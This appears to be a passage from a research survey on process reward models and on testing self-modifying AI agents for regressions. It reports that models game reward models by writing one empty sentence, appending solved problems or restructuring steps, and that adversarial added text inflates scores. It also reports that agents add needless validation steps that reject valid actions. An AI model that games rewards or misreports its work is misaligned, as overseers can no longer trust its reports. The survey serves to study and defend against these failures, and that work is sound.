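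Noise is one reason for caution about going further. PRO-CUA points out that training can tolerate a PRM that is sometimes wrong because it averages over many states and actions, whereas a single wrong preference can decide a choice between a few options. An acceptance decision falls in between, because it averages over tasks but happens only once per candidate. Step scores may also be less necessary in coding, where most of this work takes place, because coding benchmarks come with tests. Finally, a loop that keeps selecting candidates for a PRM's approval will tend to find ones that the PRM wrongly approves of.

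For now, the evidence better supports using step scores for diagnosis. The proposer can use them to find where attempts go wrong, while whether the resulting change is kept depends on outcomes on separate tasks.

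## How process reward models fail under optimization

A PRM can rank ordinary solutions well and still fail on solutions a search has chosen for their high scores. Suppose it gives a top score to one worthless solution in a thousand. A developer who checks 100 solutions will probably not notice. A search that scores a million solutions and keeps the top scorers will keep about a thousand of these mistakes. If the problems are so hard that correct solutions are even rarer, most of the solutions it keeps will be worthless.

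*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model learns from one distribution of outputs but optimization produces another, and accuracy on the first doesn't guarantee accuracy on the second. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, add that strong optimization tends to produce the kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data.

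### Reward-model overoptimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect before PRMs were common, using reward models that score whole answers. Human judgments would have cost too much, so the study used a large "gold" reward model instead. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models to predict its choices. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies in two ways. *Best-of-N* sampling generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning repeatedly samples answers, scores them and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring ones more likely.

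They measured how far optimization had moved the outputs by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each optimized output, take the logarithm of how much more likely it has become, then average over all of them. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

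α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the benefit wears off. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data improved the gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more.

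This decline is different from the winner's curse. With the independent, normally distributed errors that Hu and Tang assumed, the true score still rises on average as the proxy score rises, though by less. The true score falls only if the errors are worse among high-scoring outputs, and testing on more tasks doesn't remove such errors.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that performance grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted divergence. Increasing K stops helping once it passes a limit that grows only with the logarithm of M, so collecting more comparisons raises that limit slowly.

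#### The pressure from a loop

For best-of-N, the divergence has an exact formula. Let u be the share of ordinary outputs that score below a given one. Keeping the best of N makes that output N·u^(N−1) times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm over the winners gives

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 80, this is about 3.4 nats. Increasing N to 1,000 raises it only to 5.9, because every sample still comes from the unchanged model.

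An adaptive loop can optimize harder than a single selection from the same number of candidates. Suppose it tests four candidates per round for 20 rounds, and each round starts from the last winner. Each choice contributes 0.64 nats of divergence, so the total could reach at most 12.7 nats, and it may be lower because later rounds can undo earlier ones. Matching 12.7 nats with a single choice among independent samples would take about 900,000 samples. Reinforcement learning also builds each step on the last, and Gao and colleagues found that its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

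"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" cautions against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, because a model can change in many ways that don't affect its score, while a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behavior.

### *Reward Under Attack*

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three public PRMs for math: two Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The Skywork PRMs estimate the chance of success, so they used the last step's score for the whole solution. Qwen's PRM looks for the first error, so for that model they used the lowest step score. The tests applied three levels of pressure.

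#### Rewording and broken logic

In the first level, which involved no optimization, Tiwari and colleagues altered solutions from ProcessBench and compared the two 7-billion-parameter PRMs' scores before and after. Edits that changed only the wording or length moved the great majority of scores by less than 0.1, as they should.

Other edits broke the logic, and the two PRMs had different weaknesses on these. One edit paired a solution with an unrelated question, such as a calculation of how far Jeff walks to work with a question about the length of a rope. Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8, but Qwen's often stayed high, probably because each line's arithmetic was still correct. Another edit added an unfounded assumption to a step. Qwen's scores for some of these solutions fell from about 1 to 0, but many others barely changed. Skywork's penalties were weaker overall.

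#### Added text

At the second level, an automated search with access to the PRM's internals looked for short pieces of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. It used eight solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a high-school math contest, then tried the same text on eight solutions to problems from the 2025 contest.

At the third level, Tiwari and colleagues trained the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 2024 problems, using only a PRM's score as the reward. The table shows the scores on the 2025 solutions with and without 100 tokens of added text, and the outcome of training.

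| PRM | Score before and after added text | Reward after training | Accuracy in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 0.305 → 0.924 | above 0.8 | 3–4% at best |
| Skywork, 7B | 0.320 → 0.377 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.287 → 0.245 | 1.0 | 0% |

#### Training on the score

Tiwari and colleagues report that training produced rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. With Skywork's PRM, the model learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. To measure how much of the increase came from style, they had the trained model's answers to the 2025 problems reworded without changing the math. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after, and 0.472 after rewording. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on how the answers were written.

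The other 57% survived rewording, but that doesn't make it an improvement in reasoning, since accuracy barely moved. Rewording had little effect on ordinary solutions, and its much larger effect here is what one would expect if training had found wording that this PRM overrates. The comparison is imperfect, because the first test used the larger Skywork PRM and the training run used the smaller one.

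With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps. The model being trained had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so its weakest step gets the maximum score.

Qwen's PRM had resisted the added text. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the minimum rule was responsible, because raising one step's score tended to lower another's. That is plausible, but the larger Skywork PRM also mostly resisted without using the minimum, so size or training data may matter too. The rule doesn't protect against a model that leaves out the difficult steps, so even a PRM that is hard to fool about a given solution can reward a model for not attempting one.

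The setting was difficult because a 1.5-billion-parameter model solves very few AIME problems, which left little correct work for training to reinforce. Other experiments show that training on a PRM's scores can produce real gains before it fails.

### Attempted remedies

#### Credit from the weakest step

Cheng and colleagues blame much of the trouble on the way reinforcement learning normally assigns credit, which is to give each step the sum of the rewards from that step onward. In Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, they replace the sum with a minimum and call the method PURE. If w is the step with the lowest reward, then step t receives

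- min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w
- 0 if t > w

If a solution's three steps get rewards of 0.9, −0.5 and 0.8, summing the rewards gives the first step 1.2, so training makes that step more likely even though the solution contains an error. Adding another harmless step worth 0.9 at the start would raise the total to 2.1. Taking the minimum instead gives the first two steps −0.5 each and the third step 0, and adding the extra step would not raise the minimum.

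Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model (PRM) on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 math problems. When they summed the rewards for each step, training collapsed by step 25 because the model learned to write remarks about its approach without solving the problems. By step 80, its average score on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. When they used the minimum step reward instead of the sum, training remained stable for over 200 steps.

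The next table gives average accuracy over the five benchmarks, in percent. "Both" means PRM rewards on all problems and answer checks on a tenth of them. "Answers only" means an outcome reward on every problem.

| Model | Before training | PRM only | Answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

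The models clearly learned from the PRM, which needed about 30% as many training steps as the outcome reward to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. Combining the two rewards worked best for all three models, but for Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost all of the advantage over the PRM alone came from one contest, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Average accuracy on the other four benchmarks rose by 0.6 points.

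These scores come from the best saved version of each model, but training on the PRM alone eventually failed in every experiment. In the main run this happened at step 270. The PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and the model began to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scores a solution from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't reflect that nothing follows. The minimum delayed reward hacking by a couple of hundred steps but didn't prevent it.

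Checking a tenth of the answers prevented it in the main run, but not in a run that gave PRM rewards double weight. At step 361, some very long and repetitive solutions ended with the right answer and passed the answer check. The PRM did not penalize the repetition, which was absent from its training data, and training collapsed four steps later.

#### Rewarding steps only when the result passes

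A second remedy is to reward good reasoning only if the outcome is right. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, apply it to programming. Their reward model grades the reasoning that a model writes before its code, giving one score between 0 and 1 for the whole of it. The total reward is

R = R_format + R_outcome + [1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0] × R_reasoning

When they removed the condition and simply added the reasoning score, the score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while coding performance stagnated. Weighting the score by the share of tests passed worked better than adding it, but not as well as the strict condition.

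With the condition, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.5% on coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% after training on outcomes alone and 50.4% before training. The design can still distinguish between attempts that all pass. *StructReward* (2026), a later method for problems that combine images and text, also multiplies its step reward by the correctness of the final answer.

The condition does not help with problems the model always fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in practice, warns that a strict condition gives an untrained agent no feedback on its steps when it most needs it. The guide recommends always rewarding safety and correct structure, and also rewarding progress that a separate check of the task's state can confirm.

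*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) takes the opposite approach to Fan and colleagues. It uses the answer check when a group of attempts includes both successes and failures, and the PRM only when every attempt fails. A 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in one dataset and 82.9% in a harder one. Agrawal and colleagues report that the method raised average accuracy by about 20% for that model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

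PRM scores may match correctness less well on harder problems, where this method relies on them. To limit the damage, the method credits each step by comparing its score with those of steps in other attempts at the same problem, so the model gains nothing from a style that raises all the scores equally.

A third possibility is to phase the step scores out. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), agents learned to edit video with tools. When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agents kept gathering evidence until their budget ran out, and 44.1% of attempts were cut off, compared with 0.3% under an outcome reward alone. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem and preserved the useful habits the agents had learned early on.

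#### Retraining the PRM

If a PRM fails on outputs unlike its training data, an obvious response is to label some of those outputs and retrain it. Lightman and colleagues did something similar when they labeled high-scoring wrong solutions, but they weren't trying to keep up with a model trained against the PRM. Cheng and colleagues call alternating between training the model and retraining the PRM essential, but they left it for future work.

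It is unclear how well retraining the process reward model would work. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that when a model and its evaluator adapt to each other, they often develop shared blind spots instead of removing them. Each round of retraining also requires new labels, and someone has to find the faults before they can label them.

#### PRMs that write out a check

Models have also learned to game generative PRMs, which Cheng and colleagues suggested might recognize empty or repetitive answers. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models trained against a generative PRM began to append a different, already solved problem to their answers. The PRM graded that problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. Rules about answer format dealt with this, but other tricks appeared when the reward depended on individual steps. Models broke simple operations into many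 tiny steps under one reward formula, to increase the share of correct steps, and put the whole solution into a single step under another.

In *FAPO* (2025), a generative reward model located the first error, and the reward was the proportion of steps before it. This helped early in training, but then models started to leave out steps, and progress stalled. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that a model trained to write critiques learned to repeat the same critique, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell. The remedy was to tell the grader to check for repetition first, which addresses only a problem that is already known.

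### DeepSeek's assessment and later evidence

The Chinese company DeepSeek decided against PRMs when it trained its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists them among the unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

1. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labeling doesn't scale.
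3. A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek also avoided learned outcome reward models for reasoning tasks, instead using rules to check answers and running code against tests. It used learned reward models for general helpfulness, but only during the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek acknowledges that PRMs are good at picking the best of several answers and at guiding a search, but says their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were small for the computation they required. It adds that these failures don't show that PRMs can't work.

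Later evidence supports the third reason when the PRM is the only source of reward. Tiwari and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both saw reward hacking in every such run. But PRMs have been more useful alongside an outcome reward than DeepSeek's account might suggest. PURE and VeriGate both showed gains, and in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026), adding step scores to an outcome-based reward raised the share of correct repairs from 48% to 53%.

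These results don't refute DeepSeek's conclusion. PURE and VeriGate used models with at most 7 billion parameters, while DeepSeek was training one with 671 billion, where any added step takes much more computation. In their survey, Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that PRMs often beat ORMs at choosing between answers but have no clear advantage as a reward for training.

### What this means for accepting changes

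Using a PRM only to help choose which candidates to keep puts much less optimization pressure on it than using it as a training reward. PURE's training scored 512 solutions and updated the weights at each step, so by step 270 the model had received feedback on about 138,000 solutions. A search over 80 prompts, by contrast, produces only 80 average scores.

Cheng and colleagues also found direct evidence that PRMs can withstand some selection. Their PRM picked the best of 1,024 solutions to each problem, which amounts to 5.9 nats of selection. Its picks were correct on 62.6% of competition problems, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote, and on 91.6% of grade-school problems, compared with 89.7%.

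However, all those solutions came from one unchanged model. A self-modifying system compares different versions of an agent, and a single edit can change every answer the agent gives. For example, a language model proposing prompts might, in the first round, tell the agent to write only what it is certain of. If the agent's answers then became short and empty, a PRM like Qwen's could prefer the new version, even though the search had tried very few candidates. Trying few candidates limits selection pressure, but it doesn't limit how much one candidate's answers can differ from those the PRM was trained on.

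The tests on altered solutions involved no training, so their results apply directly to a PRM used as a fitness function. A PRM that gives high scores to answers to the wrong question will do so whether those answers result from new weights, a new prompt or a fault in the code that passes questions to the model. The known tricks are also worth checking for, since an agent can easily be prompted to write more steps, fewer steps or nothing of substance.

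Not all of the remedies carry over. Requiring a correct outcome is simple to adopt. The acceptance rule counts step scores only for tasks that the agent solved, and rejects any candidate that solves fewer tasks than the incumbent. PURE's credit assignment has no counterpart, because an acceptance rule judges a whole candidate and doesn't train individual steps. VeriGate's protection doesn't carry over either, because it cancels a bonus that all attempts in a group share. If only the candidate's attempts have the new style, the bonus remains in the comparison with the incumbent.

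Nobody appears to have tested how quickly a search over prompts or code would find a PRM's faults. The collapses at steps 25 and 270, and the 43% share for style, come from training, so they don't predict what would happen in a search over a few dozen candidates. If a model's weights were trained with a PRM as the reward, that PRM can't independently check the result, however few candidates it compares.

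Tiwari and colleagues' rewording experiment suggests a test for the other cases that takes little compute. A separate model rewords the answers of both versions, and the PRM scores them again. If the candidate's lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04, about 60% of the original lead came from style. The remaining lead may still not reflect a real improvement, as the Skywork run showed, so the developer would also need to check whether the candidate gets more answers right.

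## Regression suites: checking that old abilities survive

A modified model can answer more questions correctly than the previous version and still fail some that the previous version got right. An average score hides these losses, so developers rerun a regression suite after every change to find them.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes regression suites from capability benchmarks. A capability benchmark measures what an agent can do, and the agent should fail most of it at first so that there is room to improve. A regression suite checks whether the agent can still do what it used to do. The incumbent should pass nearly all of it, so that any drop points to a fault. Once an agent reliably solves a benchmark task, its developers can move the task into the regression suite, a step Anthropic calls graduation.

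The selection sets in earlier sections work like capability benchmarks, because a gain on one task can offset a loss on another. A regression suite checks only old abilities, so an exact copy of the incumbent would pass it. A self-modifying system therefore needs both kinds of test.

The tests in a coding benchmark such as SWE-bench check that an agent's fix does not break the user's project, but they don't show whether the agent can still solve the problems it solved before it was modified.

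### What an average hides

A higher average can hide losses. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, counted the tasks that a new prompt fixed (recoveries) and those it broke (regressions). The sum of the two is the *churn*. They had GPT-5 rewrite the prompts of two smaller models, whose weights stayed fixed. On 393 multiple-choice questions, the new prompts raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 75.1% to 77.2%. The model recovered 31 questions and lost 23, about 8% of those it had previously answered correctly. On 49 legal questions, GPT-4.1 Mini recovered seven and lost six. In five of the nine comparisons, churn was at least five times the net change. But GPT-4.1 Mini made a large gain without any losses on a task about protecting private information, where it recovered ten of 38 items.

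Some of these regressions are probably noise. Xu and colleagues found that even an unchanged model can give different answers across two runs.

New weights can have the same effect. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of open models such as Qwen and Llama. Their *negative flip rate* is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong:

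NFR = P(new model wrong | old model right)

On a benchmark of short programming problems, the old models each solved between 43 and 125 problems. Each successor failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, which was at least 8% in every case. People made these updates, but a system that retrains itself could lose abilities in the same way.

Losses can also build up as an agent adapts to new work. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, let a system rewrite the workflow of a simulated customer-service agent after failures on hard tasks. The system kept adding validation steps that each made sense for the task that prompted them, but together they made the agent reject valid actions and give up on tasks it could have finished. When the researchers told the system which behaviors of the original workflow to preserve, the final agent solved 52.8% of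 simple tasks instead of 41.8%, and 33.4% of hard tasks instead of 23.9%. In this case, protecting old abilities did not hinder learning new ones. The researchers also saw old abilities decline when they let agents update their skills, memories or weights.

### Why one run of each test is not enough

Conventional software tests check for the same output every time. Because an agent's output varies, a rule that requires a perfect score will reject good candidates. Suppose the current agent independently passes each of 50 tests 98% of the time. The chance that it passes all 50 in one run is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so the rule would reject an exact copy of it 64% of the time.

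Tolerating a few failures fixes this but lets some regressions through. If the rule allows up to three failures, the unchanged agent passes 98% of the time, but a candidate that has completely lost one of the 50 abilities still passes 93% of the time. Rerunning the failed tests helps, because a test of an intact ability will almost certainly pass on a second or third try, while a test of a lost ability will fail again.

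Partial losses are harder to detect. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate on a task will pass three runs in a row 42% of the time. A suite that runs each task three times could therefore miss a drop from near-certain success to 75%.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, therefore defines a regression in terms of success rates:

p_new < p_base − δ

Here p_base and p_new are the success rates of the incumbent and the candidate on one scenario, and δ is the largest drop the developer will tolerate. The result of the test can be pass, fail or, if there were too few runs to tell, inconclusive. An acceptance rule must also specify what happens after an inconclusive result. Keeping the incumbent is safer, but it rejects more improvements.

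Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points in the success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. This is about right if the incumbent is known to succeed 90% of the time. If its success rate also has to be measured, each version needs about twice as many runs. Even at 100 runs per scenario, a suite of 50 scenarios would need 5,000 runs, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run. Stopping as soon as the evidence was clear reduced the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments. Even with that saving, few developers could afford to run such a suite on every candidate, and most of the systems described below use far fewer runs.

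### Cheaper tests for changes to code

If only the harness code has changed, a test can reuse recorded model outputs instead of calling the model again. *Chronicle* (2026) records every model call and tool call in a failed run. To test a fix, it runs the new code at the chosen points and supplies the recorded results everywhere else. A full replay reproduced each of six failed runs identically 20 times without calling a model. Tests built from these recordings caught the original faults and accepted the correct fixes. Recordings are much less useful for testing a new prompt or new weights, because they show only what the old version did.

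Ordinary software tests also take few resources to run, but they may not check the behavior that matters. In *Small but Mighty*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write revisions of eight modules in the harness of mini-swe-agent, a small open-source coding agent. Some revisions preserved the module's behavior, while others changed it in ways that are easy to miss, such as storing a value that should be read afresh each time. The project's own tests rejected only 25.3% of the 217 revisions that changed behavior, and only 2.6% of those to the module that calls the language model.

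The researchers then generated new tests and selected those that detected small faults deliberately added to the original code. These tests rejected 59.9% of the behavior-changing revisions and 4.0% of the 253 harmless ones, taking about 3.5 seconds per decision. They would also reject many deliberate improvements, since fixing a module usually changes what it does. Such tests suit revisions meant only to make the code faster or tidier.

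### The Self-Healing Harness

*Self-Healing Harness*, introduced earlier, tests changes to an agent's behavioral rules while its weights stay fixed. When the agent's scores stall or fall, it receives a notice and writes a rule to prevent the same failure. For example, it might tell itself to check which account is logged in before making a purchase. The rule applies provisionally while a separate program, which the agent can't edit, decides whether to keep it:

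1. The program replays up to three past sessions that had the same kind of failure, with the new rule in force.
2. It also replays up to two *protected* sessions, chosen because the agent scored well on at least some measures.
3. It scores each session from 0 to 1 on several measures, such as task completion and correct use of tools.
4. It keeps the rule if the target measure rises by at least 0.05 in at least one of the failed sessions, and no measure falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

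If Δⱼ(sᵢ) is the change in measure j on session i, and t is the target measure, the test requires

Δₜ(sᵢ) ≥ 0.05 for some failed session i, and Δⱼ(sᵢ) > −0.05 for every i and j

No gain can make up for a violation of the second condition.

Over 16 runs with four models, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the program kept 1,244. Replay caused 383 of the rejections. In 172 of these, the rule did not fix the failure that had prompted it. In the other 211, or 55% of the 383, it fixed the failure but made something else worse. According to *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, testing only the original failure would have let all 211 through.

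This is good evidence that fixing a failure often makes something else worse, but the 55% figure could be too high or too low. With only two protected sessions per replay, the program must have missed some damage. It must also have rejected some harmless rules, because a chance drop on any one measure is enough for a rejection. If a replay made 20 comparisons, each with a 3% chance of showing a 0.05 drop by luck alone, the program would reject 46% of harmless rules. The researchers did not measure how often a second replay would lead to the same decision.

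When replay is impossible, the program checks the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure stops or its rate falls by at least 0.05. If there is no earlier record, it sets the earlier failure rate to 100%. A useless rule can then easily pass, because one session without the failure is enough. If the failure actually occurs in 30% of sessions, at least one of the next three will be free of it 97% of the time. This version of the test also has no protected sessions. The agents on Terminal-Bench, where replay was unavailable, never had a rule rejected.

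Average task scores were higher with the system than without it in all 16 comparisons, but the difference was statistically clear in only two. The study did not include a version of the system that accepted every rule without testing it, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting bad rules.

### The Two-Gate rule

Some regressions may be worth accepting if the gains are large enough. Cai and colleagues work out when a gain on failed tasks outweighs any losses elsewhere, for agents that change their harness and keep the same model. They use three quantities:

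- Z is the incumbent's failure rate.
- L is how much the failed tasks add to the overall gain. It equals the average improvement on those tasks multiplied by Z.
- D is the average size of the change, up or down, on the tasks at which the incumbent succeeded. These are the *retained* tasks.

An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a task can belong partly to both groups. A task that the incumbent solves 70% of the time counts mostly as retained.

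The overall gain is L plus the average change on retained tasks, weighted by their share, 1 − Z. If D is at most δ, the worst case is that every one of those changes is a loss. Therefore

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ

Suppose the incumbent fails on 30% of tasks, and the candidate improves on those by an average of 0.20. Then L is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. If the average score on the other 70% falls by at most 0.05, the overall gain is at least 0.06 − 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.025.

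In practice, a developer has only estimates of L, D and Z, written with hats below, and each may be wrong by up to some amount ε. The *Two-Gate rule* sets a minimum τ for L and a maximum δ for D. It accepts a candidate if

L̂ ≥ τ and D̂ ≤ δ

and if the guaranteed gain is still positive after allowing for the errors:

τ − ε_L − (1 − Ẑ + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0

Take τ = 0.06 and δ = 0.05, with possible errors of 0.02 in L, 0.02 in Z and 0.01 in D. The guaranteed gain becomes

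0.06 − 0.02 − (0.70 + 0.02)(0.05 + 0.01) = 0.04 − 0.0432 = −0.0032

The result is just below zero, so the rule rejects a change that would have been safe to accept if the measurements were exact. More test runs would reduce the errors and might reverse the decision. As with the tests in the section on noise, a system that makes many decisions also needs to limit its total chance of error.

The rule is also weak because D counts improvements as well as losses. A candidate that improves by 0.06 on every retained task fails the second gate when δ is 0.05.

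Randomness also inflates simple estimates of D. If two identical agents each succeed at a task 80% of the time, and a developer runs each three times, their measured success rates will differ by 0.23 on average, although the true difference is zero. The error terms have to allow for this, so a strict limit on D requires many runs of each task.

### A ceiling on improvement

An agent that keeps improving will reach a point where the Two-Gate rule can't accept anything more. Suppose an agent, scored only pass or fail, succeeds at 96% of tasks. Fixing every remaining failure would add 0.04. But if δ is 0.05, the rule sets aside 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048 for possible losses, so even a perfect candidate could not pass. If J is the incumbent's average score and ε is the total allowance for errors, the rule can accept a change only when

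J < 1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε

With δ at 0.05 and perfect measurement, the ceiling for this kind of agent is about 95.2%. An error allowance of 0.05 lowers it to about 90.5%. Reducing δ raises the ceiling but makes the second gate harder to pass.

Cai and colleagues' solution is to subtract the candidate's measured losses instead of the largest change the rule allows. Let D⁻ be the average loss on retained tasks, counting any improvement as zero. The *Measured-margin rule* accepts a candidate if D̂⁻ is within a set limit and

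L̂ − ε_L − (1 − Ẑ + ε_Z)(D̂⁻ + ε_D⁻) > 0

Suppose the candidate's measured loss in the earlier example is only 0.01, with a possible error of 0.03. The guaranteed gain is then 0.04 − 0.72 × 0.04, or about 0.011, so the rule accepts the change. The rule can also accept improvements above the old ceiling if the candidate does little damage and the measurements are precise enough.

Precise measurement requires more test runs as the remaining gains shrink. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of runs must grow at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the gap between the agent's score and a perfect one. Halving the gap therefore at least doubles the minimum. The testing procedure they analyze needs many more runs, because its number of tasks and its number of runs per task both grow roughly as 1/u², so halving the gap multiplies the total by about 16.

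An experiment on data-science programming problems shows that a strict test can miss many useful changes. Three methods each produced 96 modifications to an agent's harness. The original test, which used 48 tasks for each group of modifications, accepted two of the 288. When Cai and colleagues retested the modifications on separate tasks, between 26% and 39% of each method's modifications appeared to meet the targets for improvement and retention. For one rejected modification, further runs supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the new tasks. The original test had estimated its L at 0.146, above the required 0.05, but the estimate was too uncertain to guarantee that L met the requirement.

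The experiment used much looser targets than the worked example, with a minimum L of 0.05 and a maximum D of 0.50. By the formula above, those targets guarantee an overall gain only for an agent that fails more than 90% of the time. The 26% to 39% are therefore promising candidates, but most have not been shown to be improvements.

### Self-Regression-Test

Both of these methods judge a candidate by how its scores change. In *Self-Regression-Test*, Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026) instead write tests for particular behaviors that an agent needs to keep. The agent has a library of skills, each consisting of written instructions and sometimes code. An existing method proposes changes to the skills, and the model's weights stay fixed. Each skill has its own regression suite:

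1. The system stores up to 64 past attempts that used the skill, including failures.
2. A language model turns these into eight tests. Each test has a reworded version of a past task, a condition to check, and a label that marks it as critical or as a warning.
3. When someone or something proposes a new version of the skill, the system runs it on all eight tests.
4. If the new version passes every test, the system commits it. If it fails critical tests that make up more than half of the suite, the system rolls back to the old version.
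5. After any other failure, the system reports what went wrong and asks for a repair. It runs the repaired version on the same tests and allows up to three repairs before it rolls back.

There are three kinds of check. An *outcome check* tests whether the answer is still right, allowing for differences in wording. A *trace check* examines how the agent reached the answer, and a *negative check* tests for mistakes from past failures. If a program can't decide whether an answer is right, five language-model judges vote.

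Trace checks can catch faults that don't yet affect the answer. In one example, a skill removes duplicate documents from its search results before ranking them. An update installs a better ranking method but accidentally drops the step that removes duplicates. The answers stay the same on searches without duplicates, but a trace check detects the missing step. The repair restores that step and keeps the better ranking method.

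#### Results

Yi and colleagues tested the system with four ways of proposing changes on three benchmarks. Across the 12 combinations, accuracy with the tests was 8.3 to 11.4 points higher on old tasks and 0.8 to 1.5 points lower on new tasks than without them.

The next table compares several methods on one benchmark of agent tasks. Erosion is the number of accuracy points lost on old tasks over 1,000 rounds. *Rehearsal* revisits old examples, and CPE, the method from Yu and colleagues, discourages changes to existing skills.

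| Method | Erosion | Accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.7 | 62.4% |
| Rehearsal | 13.1 | 58.5% |
| CPE, weaker setting | 11.2 | 56.6% |
| CPE, stronger setting | 7.9 | 49.1% |
| Self-Regression-Test | 7.3 | 60.9% |

CPE's stronger setting prevented almost as much erosion, but the agent learned much less. Limiting how much a skill can change also blocks large, harmless changes, which tests can allow.

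Repairs account for much of the difference in learning. When the system could only accept or reject updates, without repairing them, erosion was almost the same, at 7.6 points, but accuracy on new tasks fell to 57.7% and the share of updates rejected rose from 14.1% to 28.8%. Many of the rejected updates evidently contained something useful as well as a fault.

#### Keeping the tests fixed during repair

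A repair loop gives a candidate several chances to pass, so changing the tests between attempts can let worse versions through. With a frozen suite, 9% of the versions accepted after repair made the agent worse on held-out old tasks. This rose to 24% when a model wrote new tests to suit each candidate, and to 13% when the new tests came only from the skill's history. A candidate that fails one set of tests may pass an easier one, and a model that sees the candidate while writing tests can mistake its faults for intended behavior.

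The difference is smaller across all accepted versions, at 6.0% with the frozen suite and 8.9% with tests written for the candidate, because most accepted versions needed no repair.

Reusing tests also saves computation. With the same testing budget and repair loop, erosion was 7.3 points with the stored suite and 8.9 points with new tests for every update. A larger budget reduced erosion with new tests to 7.1 points, but raised the testing overhead from 14% to 23% of running time.

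### How much of the old behavior do the tests cover?

A regression suite can protect only what it tests. Yi and colleagues define *coverage*, Cov, as the share of old tasks for which passing the suite guarantees that performance has not fallen. For one accepted change to one skill, they prove that

average loss ≤ 1 − Cov

The proof is short. Covered tasks lose nothing by definition, and an uncovered task can lose at most its whole reward, which is 1.

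The guarantee is weak even when coverage is high. With 80% coverage, the average loss can still be 20 points. An agent that solves 59% of its old tasks could fall to 39% after a single accepted update, and the next update could lower its score further. Errors in the checks raise this limit. With a 7% chance of error on covered tasks, roughly what the researchers measured for language-model judges, the maximum average loss becomes 0.20 + 0.07 × 0.80, or 25.6 points.

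Actual losses were much smaller than this worst case. The default suite covered 86% of old tasks, so the limit was 14 points per update. Total erosion over 1,000 rounds was 7.3 points.

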